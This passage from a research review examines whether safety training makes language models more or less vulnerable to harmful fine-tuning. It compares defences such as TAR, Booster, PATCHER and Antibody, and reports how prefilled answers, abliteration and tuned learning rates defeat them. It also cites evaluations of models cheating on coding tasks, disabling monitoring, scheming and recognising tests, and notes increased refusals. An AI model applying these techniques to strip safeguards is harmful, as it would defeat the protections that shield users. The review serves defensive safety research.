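The constraint works only if the developer controls the later fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose it on customers, and can also filter out examples with large gradients, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Recovery training and defences trained on simulated attacks build protection into the weights, so only these methods provide evidence about how susceptible the model itself is. Combining the constraint with recovery training gave no consistent further gain.

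### Later work on depth

Other researchers have since deepened safety training by different methods. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identified tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned model did in harmful contexts, and trained the aligned model to suppress them. On Llama 2 7B Chat, this cut the success rate of attacks that supply the start of an answer from 23.0% to 0.5%, while training on recovery examples cut it to 0.8%. After harmless fine-tuning, both methods scored 4.4 and the original model 21.4 on a measure that the paper calls a rejection rate, though it appears to treat lower as safer. The favoured tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting, so the divergence between two models should not be read as a measure of either one's safety.

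An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), used the method to repair models after fine-tuning had weakened them. After the repair, attacks that supplied the start of an answer still succeeded 44.5% of the time, so deep alignment seems easier to add before fine-tuning than to restore afterward.

The order of training can also affect the depth of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference tuning with a version that introduces the material in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly overall and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. The paper links this to better resistance when an attacker supplies the start of an answer, an easier test than harmful fine-tuning.

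*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request and state a decision before it replies. Training then changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. Replacing that decision still made replies safer or less safe, so the method may partly move the weak point to a later position.

Two results suggest that depth is an incomplete explanation. Lyu and colleagues showed that inserting a short harmful passage well into a refusal can turn the rest of the answer harmful, so a long safe opening is not enough. They argue that models should learn to recover at any point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's internal state there, signs that the model recognises harm become clearer further into a harmful answer. Models may therefore still recognise harm late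 in an answer but lack a link from that recognition to refusal. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

### Different amounts of safety training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, came close to the ideal test of prior alignment. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on zero, 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples, then fine-tuned every parameter on 100 harmless examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. Before this fine-tuning, the extra safety training had reduced harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 6–7% to zero. The table shows the rates after fine-tuning.

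| Model and harmless dataset | No extra safety training | 256 examples | About 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

In all four comparisons, models given a small amount of extra safety training ended up more harmful after fine-tuning than models without it. This supports the susceptibility claim in its strict sense, which requires a more harmful final model and not just a larger loss of safety. A large amount helped in three of the four comparisons, so extra safety training didn't consistently help or hurt. With only two random seeds, the smaller differences may be noise. The fine-tuning was also unusually destructive. A hundred harmless examples cut the original Llama's score on a general knowledge test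 from 68.6% to 55.0%, so some of the lost refusals may reflect general damage.

Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network's last layers rather than to positions in the answer. They argue that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but these layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would probably restore refusals whatever caused the failure.

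Their evidence on repair is more convincing. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero, and so few could hardly have taught the model what is harmful from scratch. Starting Llama's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate of harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256 extra examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000. The longer training apparently had a much larger lasting effect than the failure rates without the phrase suggested. These results are compatible with Qi's account, since a failure in the last layers would show in the first token.

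### Models that return to their pretrained behaviour

The main evidence that models with more alignment training lose their alignment faster comes from Ji and colleagues, who call the tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour "elasticity". They start from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it, since likely tokens need only short codes. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so its pretraining data, alignment data and any later opposing data compete for capacity, each with influence in proportion to its size. The pretraining set is by far the largest, so the theory predicts that alignment erodes faster than pretraining. The proof assumes the model learns all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes last. It also compares two datasets within one model, so it doesn't establish that a model with more alignment data will lose its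 alignment faster than one with less.

Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, which were either favourable film reviews or safe answers to questions. They then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 "negative" examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive data scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster under a small amount of negative data. The decline then slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour.

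A better-aligned model can lose safety faster under harmful fine-tuning and still end up safer than the others. If the same negative data takes every model halfway back to its pretrained level, the best-aligned model loses the most points but remains the safest. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation between prior alignment and loss therefore doesn't establish that alignment backfired. That would require the more aligned model's safety score to fall below the less aligned model's. Ji and colleagues say in their text and in a figure caption that models with more positive data perform worse after negative fine-tuning. However, their reported results describe only a quicker drop that levels off, and they plot the scores without tabulating them. The claim that better-aligned models end up less safe is therefore much less secure than the claim that they lose safety faster.

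The same caution applies to size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their trained behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. A 72-billion-parameter model also reverted, but Ji and colleagues tested it only on film reviews. When they trained models on negative reviews first, training on positive reviews undid that too, again more readily in larger models. Elasticity therefore looks more like a general property of fine-tuning than a weakness specific to alignment.

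Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the safety experiment on pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with three random seeds. The models quickly returned to their starting level no matter how long the first stage lasted. More alignment training therefore gave little protection, but it didn't clearly make the models more fragile.

Their theory also gives a reason to doubt that the best-aligned models must lose alignment fastest. In its simplest form, the change in alignment is proportional to

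p(1 − p) · [(1 − p)b − pa + d]

where p is the probability of an aligned answer, a and b measure how narrow the model's ranges of aligned and misaligned answers are, and d is the pull of the new training data. The term −pa, which drives the return to old behaviour, grows by a tenth as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Over the same range the factor p(1 − p) shrinks ninefold, so a very well-aligned model should at first lose ground slowly.

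### Depth, amount and variety

Researchers can change the depth of safety training without changing the amount, and vice versa. Qi and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 on the same 256 recovery examples but varied the longest harmful opening the model had to recover from. When they then supplied 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 56.1% of the time on the original model, 30.6% on the version trained on openings of up to five tokens, and 3.4% on the version trained on openings of up to 100. In Guo's experiment, by contrast, using 40 times as many ordinary safety examples changed the outcome by at most 26 points.

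Huang and colleagues also tested the variety of safe answers, training models on four sets that ranged from one fixed refusal to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster during later fine-tuning, even when that fine-tuning was harmless and even when models were compared at the same level of safety. This could explain why Guo's small dose of safety training backfired, since its 256 similar refusals may have taught the models a narrow habit, but nobody has tested this.

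Longer safety training has a benefit that a safety score can miss. Huang and colleagues reversed the alignment of several models until their scores were about equal, then aligned them again. The models that had originally received more alignment training recovered faster. Models that had been trained more on bad behaviour also relearned it faster, so a model that became broadly misaligned and then received corrective training could become misaligned again after a few steps.

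Recovery training cut the success rate of harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 55.2%, but part of that drop could come from the extra examples rather than from depth. The most useful missing experiment would train copies of one model on equal numbers of safety examples at different depths, then fine-tune them all on the same harmful data.

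## Training a model in advance against harmful fine-tuning

Recovery training taught Llama 2 to turn a bad answer into a refusal, but it never exposed the model to harmful fine-tuning. Other defences simulate that attack during safety training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, measures the damage, and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would do less damage. This is a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attack changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. If the protection survives an attacker's fine-tuning, then some kinds of safety training make a model less susceptible to induced misalignment.

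### One round of simulated attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, state the problem in a general form and propose a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). The developer looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

In this formula, attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated attack produces starting from θ, and E is an average over attacks with different data and settings. L_TR is low when the attacked model still behaves safely on the dataset D_TR. L_retain is low when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities on the harmless dataset D_retain. The two λs set the relative weight of these losses. The objective has two levels because the developer's minimisation contains the attacker's, which lowers the loss on harmful examples.

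One round of training has four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, for 64 steps in TAR.
2. Test the attacked copy on D_TR and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
3. Test the original model on harmless data and compute the gradient that would preserve its abilities.
4. Discard the copy and update the original weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

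The last step uses a shortcut because an exact gradient would have to trace how a change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a lot of compute. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, on the assumption that a change that helps the attacked copy would help equally if the developer made it before the attack.

### What the defences alter

Vaccine (2024) simulates only one effect of an attack, a shift in the model's hidden representations. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) gives its equations. If h is the output of an attention layer and g is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to h, Vaccine replaces h with h + ρ · g/‖g‖. This moves h a distance ρ in the direction that increases that loss fastest, and the model learns to refuse despite the shift. RepNoise, from Rosati's group, trains the model's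 representations of harmful text to resemble random noise, which should leave less information for an attacker to use.

Booster works on the weights. It computes the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, g_h, takes one small step in the direction an attacker would take, and computes the gradient again, g̃_h. It then updates the original weights with

g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the ordinary safety gradient. The added term reduces the progress an attacker makes in one step. Suppose that one step would cut the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.0 at one setting of the weights, and from 3.0 to 2.9 at another. Booster favours the second, where the attacker needs more steps.

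*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes this goal as finding weights around which the harmful loss is nearly flat. With a constant λ, this part of the method would be the same as Booster, but Antibody adjusts λ at every step and sets it to zero when the ordinary safety gradient already flattens the loss enough. It also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step.

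TAR simulates much longer attacks than Booster. Tamirisa and colleagues used it mainly to make Llama 3 8B Instruct forget knowledge useful for building weapons, then tried to restore that knowledge with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions averaged 35.2% after the attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. A model that had unlearned the material by an earlier method recovered to 64.9%. TAR did much less for refusals, which are closer to induced misalignment because they depend on what a model is willing to do and not just what it knows. After five attacks, the average jailbreak success rate was 63.9%, versus 72.5% for the ordinary model.

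### Failures under changed settings

The main objection to these defences is that they may stop only the attacks their developers tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the models that the original teams had released. (Xiangyu Qi also led the work on the first few tokens of an answer.)

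With RepNoise protection, Llama 2 7B Chat had still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but the original code always presented those examples in the same order. Qi's team shuffled them and ran the attack five times, as an attacker could. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Repeating three of the original attacks on TAR gave a similar result. The published figures were within the range of the new runs, but the most successful run of each attack restored biosecurity accuracy to over 60%.

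TAR's protection came partly from an unstable start to fine-tuning. Gradients in the first few steps were so large that they probably pushed the weights off course. To avoid this, Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually, from 30 steps to 100, and then gradually lowered the rate. With these changes, the attack worked consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected an earlier training loss because it disrupted only the opening steps of an attack, but TAR seems to still have some of that weakness.

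The protection also made the model less capable. The second released version of the TAR model scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original, and its score on a coding test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also gave harmful answers to 18.8% of the HEx-PHI instructions, up from 4.3%, apparently because training against one kind of harm had weakened the refusals that covered others.

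In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to seven defences, including Booster, TAR and a later version of Vaccine. They applied each to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. For every attack, they searched 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how willing, specific and convincing the answers are.

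Four of the defences, including Booster, ended within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The later version of Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

The results were better against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against this attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. Booster may therefore be useful to a company that checks its customers' data and limits how long they can train. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 however the researchers tuned the defence.

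An attacker who has the weights may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two simpler attacks: supplying the start of a harmful answer, and abliteration, which removes the internal signal associated with refusal. It proposes adding abliteration to safety training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test of how well an open model is protected.

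### Longer simulated attacks

TAR's 64 simulated steps are few compared with what an attacker can run, so an obvious remedy is to simulate more. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, does this with a method called PATCHER. Each round starts with 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The method records the total change in the weights, δ, and then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

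α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The model therefore learns to refuse both with and without the damage. After 15 rounds, PATCHER has run 4,500 attack steps. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence updates would have taken 4.5 million. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors.

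The paper also gives a theoretical reason to simulate longer attacks. The defender's gradient is only an estimate, and its relative error is at most about

η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)]

where η is the learning rate and T_test and T_train are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Longer simulated attacks shrink the second term but not the first, so some error can remain even when the lengths match. The proof also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data as the simulated one.

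The main experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B. The attacker fine-tuned every weight for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 20.9% with PATCHER and 51.1% with ordinary safety training. Fifty simulated steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and then levelled off, possibly because the simulated and real attacks used different data. Using each δ for fewer updates also helped, reducing the success rate on one set of requests from 18.2% at 1,000 updates to 8.8% at 200.

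The researchers then varied the attack, as the critics of earlier defences had recommended.

| Attack on Qwen2.5 1.5B | Success after ordinary safety training | Success after PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| General instructions in place of mathematics | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| RMSProp optimiser | 55.7% | 44.9% |
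| Muon optimiser | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Preference tuning towards harmful answers, then fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.1% |

PATCHER still helped in most of these tests, but several simple changes to the attack removed much of its advantage. More fine-tuning steps on the same data did not eliminate this advantage, but a larger harmful dataset weakened the defence. Longer simulated attacks make the model harder to corrupt, but an attacker can undo much of that protection by trying a few learning rates. The researchers suggest simulating attacks with a wider range of learning rates and optimisers.

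The size of the benefit also depends on which model judges the answers. The headline figures come from Qwen3-Max. When four other language models judged the default attack, its success rate was 13.5% to 21.6% against ordinary safety training and 10.2% to 16.9% against PATCHER. PATCHER did better with every judge, but it reduced attack success by only 22% to 27%, compared with 59% when Qwen3-Max was the judge. With some judges, the difference was about as large as the variation between PATCHER's own runs.

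PATCHER seems to reduce ordinary ability less than TAR does. After later fine-tuning on general instructions, the protected model scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for a model given ordinary safety training. But the paper mostly measures ability after this fine-tuning, so it gives less evidence about the model a developer would release. Setting α to 1, so that the model trained only on damaged weights, sometimes made its answers incoherent.

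### Defences for fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can combine advance training with controls on the fine-tuning itself, as Antibody does. During the customer's fine-tuning, Antibody compares the probability the model assigns to each example answer with the probability it assigns to a standard refusal, and gives less weight to examples where the refusal is more likely. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by using LoRA to fine-tune models on 1,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers.

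| Model | Ordinary safety training | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 14.5% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.1% | 22.1% | 0.9% |

Antibody didn't reduce what the models learned from the harmless examples. They solved 46.6% of the mathematics problems on average, compared with 44.1% after ordinary safety training. On Llama 2, harmful answers stayed below 1.5% as the harmful share of the data rose to 25%, and below 10% when training lasted 100 passes through the data. Harmful answers began to rise significantly once the learning rate reached ten times the default.

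But much of this protection depends on the company's control over fine-tuning, as with the constraint on opening tokens. With the flatness training alone, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 13.0% of the time, a higher rate than with Booster. Adding the weights reduced the rate to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training, which is meant partly to keep those weights accurate, reduced it to 1.2%. Antibody did worse when the harmless data consisted of general instructions, with 24.2% harmful answers. PATCHER also had trouble with general instructions, perhaps because they resemble harmful requests more than mathematics does. However, Antibody's test on general instructions also used many more passes through the data and was run only once.

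Akram and colleagues tested whether Vaccine and Booster protect different things. They combined the two in one training procedure for Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned the model on 500 harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation system scored the answers, giving safer content lower scores. Before the harmful fine-tuning, every version refused all the test requests.

| Defence | Moderation score after attack | Requests refused after attack |
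|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster | 0.401 | 50% |
| Both | 0.315 | 20% |
| Both, repeated | 0.329 | 40% |

The combination produced the safest content, while Booster kept the most refusals. The two measures can differ because an answer can comply with a request without containing much harmful content. If the pattern is real, researchers who measure only refusals will rank these defences differently from those who measure only content.

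The experiment used only ten requests, which is too few to establish that. The model refused two more of them in a repeat run with the same method, and the difference between 20% and 50% is not statistically significant. The evidence that Vaccine's perturbation makes content safer is a little better, since the moderation score fell to 0.221 when Akram and colleagues doubled the perturbation's strength. They didn't test an undefended model, so it's unclear how much any of the defences helped.

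### Protection and model size

Nobody appears to have shown that these defences work better on larger models. Most tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to reveal a trend. PATCHER covers the widest range of model sizes, and its results can be averaged over the same three sets of requests.

| Model | Success after ordinary safety training | Success after PATCHER | Relative reduction |
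|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.1% | 20.9% | 59% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.4% | 28.2% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 46.0% | 40% |

The larger models ended up less safe, and the relative reduction in attack success rate was smaller for larger models. But the rate fell by about the same number of percentage points for the smallest and largest models (30 and 31). The odds of a successful attack also fell by similar factors, to between a quarter and a third of their original value. The three models belong to different families, so the higher success rates on Llama 3 8B may have little to do with its size.

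Hossain and colleagues tested larger models only without these defences. After harmful LoRA training, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 for harmfulness, compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8B version. Under another fine-tuning attack, the two Qwen models scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. The larger models' higher scores may partly reflect better writing, as in the data poisoning experiments.

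Their comparison of pretrained and post-trained models also shows no consistent effect of prior alignment. After malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its pretrained version, and other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. Post-trained Llama 3 models, however, were usually slightly more harmful than their pretrained versions, because they refused about as often but gave harmful answers of higher quality.

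A proper test of whether model size matters would apply one defence to several models from the same family, then search separately for the best attack settings against each. Memory limits may be one reason nobody has done this. PATCHER's developers repeatedly ran out of memory when they tried to retrain TAR on Llama 3 8B, and had to use the released version instead.

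## Reinforcing good behaviour before harmful fine-tuning

Defences built on simulated attacks work best against the attack the developer chose, and less well against variations on it. A less specific approach is to reward good behaviour in realistic conversations, then measure how much of it survives prompts or fine-tuning that push the other way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call this resistance to change persistence in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They reasoned that if the effects of training on one kind of bad behaviour can spread, as in emergent misalignment, the effects of training on good behaviour might also spread and be hard to undo.

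### Rewarding beneficial traits

The team chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about irreversible harm, and fairness that doesn't depend on who benefits. A language model then wrote conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change. If an update is unavoidable, a good answer limits it to a few robots on their chargers and includes a plan for reversing it.

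These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard round of reinforcement learning. The team didn't first train the model on documents describing good behaviour, a step used in some pretraining experiments. For comparison, they trained a second model from the same starting point with the same amount of compute, but only on standard data.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The reward mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the traits improved results on seven of ten representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following in the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of the ten.

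Good behaviour also spread between domains. A model whose 5% contained only health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher means less cheating). On the general misalignment test based on Betley's work, its score rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be due to chance.

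Some of the trait-trained model's overall improvement comes from refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts that neither refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11. But scores improved by an average of 0.20 on the seven tests that measured traits the model had trained on, and by only 0.06 on the other 13. The gains on scheming and on deception in the chain of thought almost disappeared.

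A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations, which are harder to recognise as tests, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on these tests was 3.6 points, much smaller than the overall average, so test recognition may explain part of the improvement but probably not all of it.

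### Prompts that assign a harmful persona

The team tested whether good behaviour persisted under prompting by putting a character description before each conversation. One character gave misleading medical guidance, another gave mental health answers that OpenAI's rules forbid, and a third was a careful, helpful clinician. The table shows average scores on five tests of health and mental health.

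| Prompt | Standard model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Forbidden mental health persona | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the standard model's score by 0.251 points and the trait-trained model's by 0.119, or 64% and 26% of their starting scores. The trait-trained model therefore ended with a higher score and lost less, both in points and as a proportion of its starting score. The 95% interval for the difference in points lost is 0.052 to 0.212. The trait-trained model also started with the higher score, so its smaller loss is the opposite of what the prior-alignment form of the susceptibility claim predicts.

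The training apparently made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it harder to steer in general. A model that ignored all persona prompts would also do well on the harmful ones, but the helpful persona raised the two models' scores by almost the same amount, 0.088 and 0.093.

This is good evidence about trait training because the standard model had the same amount of reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers because the personas were fixed text that nobody adapted to the model that resisted them. All five tests also concerned health, which was one of the training domains.

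### Learning bad advice without generalising from it

For the fine-tuning test, the team trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. This time they used a model from before reinforcement learning as the comparison. HealthBench and HealthBench Professional measure the quality of medical answers, so they show how well each model learned to give bad advice. The other three tests measure how far the bad behaviour spread beyond medical advice.

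| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the comparison model, but the bad behaviour mostly did not generalise. For every point lost on the two health tests, the comparison model lost about 1.1 points on the three alignment tests, and the trait-trained model lost about 0.4. These ratios are rough because the tests use different scales, but the difference is large.

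The most resistant models in the EMERGE benchmark may have stayed aligned only because they hadn't learned the harmful task. The trait-trained model clearly had learned it, so that can't explain its resistance. It resisted emergent misalignment but not the harmful fine-tuning itself, so trait training would hardly hinder somebody who wants a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

The trait-trained model may, though, just have been at an earlier stage of the same decline. Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misalignment tends to appear after a model has learned much of the narrow task, and the trait-trained model's scores had fallen somewhat less on both health tests. More fine-tuning might have lowered its other scores too. HealthBench is a poor measure of how much less it had learned, because models in the study started at roughly 0.4, so a fall of more than 0.3 leaves little room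 for further decline. Comparing the models at several points during fine-tuning where their medical answers were equally bad would settle this.

### Whether the traits or the extra training helped

The main weakness is that the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, as Jagadeesh and colleagues confirm in an accompanying blog post. The trait-trained model had a full round of it, of which only 5% rewarded the traits. The other 95% could also have made its behaviour harder to change, for instance by reinforcing the same way of answering over many updates. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the paper.

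A better experiment would fine-tune three models that share a starting point: one without reinforcement learning, one with standard reinforcement learning, and one with the 5% of trait data. If their losses are L₀, L_s and L_t, the total benefit splits into two parts:

L₀ − L_t = (L₀ − L_s) + (L_s − L_t)

The first part is the effect of standard reinforcement learning, and the second is the effect of adding the traits. For the alignment questions, L₀ is 0.46 and L_t is 0.07, so the total benefit is 0.39. If the standard model lost 0.40, the traits would account for 0.33 of that benefit. If it lost 0.10, they would account for 0.03, and the experiment would mainly be evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

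The missing model already exists, since it was the comparison in the persona test. The version rewarded for general helpfulness exists too, and fine-tuning it would show whether the conversations alone provide some protection. Each comparison should also use several training runs. The error bars on the paper's training curves cover variation between test answers, not between runs, and Schreiber and Goldstein's repeat runs sometimes differed in whether a model became misaligned at all.

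The persona results are weak evidence that the traits produced the resistance, because the model trained with standard reinforcement learning remained easy to steer. But resistance to a prompt may depend on different things than resistance to a change in the weights. The study also doesn't compare models of different sizes, so it bears only on whether prior alignment affects susceptibility.

### Models that never learned to refuse

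In OpenAI's earlier o3-mini experiment, reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for insecure code or for inaccurate health, legal or car maintenance advice. The "helpful-only" version, which had no safety training, became the most misaligned, but the ordinary o3-mini also became misaligned in many cases. Because such training can also make models incoherent, the team used the latest checkpoint of each model that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time.

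Safety training made no meaningful difference when the attack was supervised fine-tuning. The same team fine-tuned GPT-4o and a helpful-only version of it, using 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each run, and both models became highly misaligned. That result contradicts the idea that safety training makes a model more fragile, but it doesn't show that safety training protects a model.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on answers it writes itself. In the simplest version of the method, an answer y contributes on average

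π(y) · A(y) · ∇ln π(y)

to an update. Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives the answer, A(y) is how far its reward exceeds the average, and ∇ln π(y) is the change to the weights that would make the answer more likely. Other things being equal, an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts has a hundredth of the influence of one it gives once in ten. If safety training makes malicious answers rare, reinforcement learning has few of them to strengthen. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, because somebody else supplies the answers, and the least likely tokens get the strongest push.

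On this account, safety training should protect a model better against misalignment from exploiting a badly designed reward than against an attacker's fine-tuning on harmful examples. The trait-trained model's resistance is somewhat surprising, then, because the team appears to have used ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical answers. The model may have resisted because rewarding good judgment affects a model more deeply than teaching it to refuse, or because of the large amount of reinforcement learning.

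The helpful-only models are also imperfect controls. The o3-mini version still refused in some domains. The GPT-4o version had extra training to answer every request, and it already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning on bad advice. The two GPT-4o models therefore differed in more than the presence of safety data.

### Strengthening a model's sense of identity

Wang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of them interpretable. One feature was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and in ordinary text it responded mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The effects of fine-tuning on bad advice may therefore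 spread because the model starts to act as a different kind of character. If so, a model with a firmer character should be harder to misalign.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tested a version of this idea that trains a model to recognise its own writing instead of teaching it good behaviour. They showed each model (GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B) 2,000 news articles, each with one summary by the model itself and one by Claude, and trained it to pick its own. They then fine-tuned it on one of several datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For comparison, they first trained other copies on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions.

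The four measures of misalignment were false answers on TruthfulQA, answers to Betley's eight open-ended questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, every kind of preparation lowered the average of the four measures, but only self-recognition lowered each of them.

| Model | Harmful dataset | Preparation that worked best |
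|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Unpopular aesthetic preferences | Self-recognition |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Risky financial advice | Self-recognition |
| Seed-OSS 36B | Unpopular aesthetic preferences | Self-recognition |
| Seed-OSS 36B | Bad medical advice | Self-recognition |
| Seed-OSS 36B | Risky financial advice | Correct medical advice |

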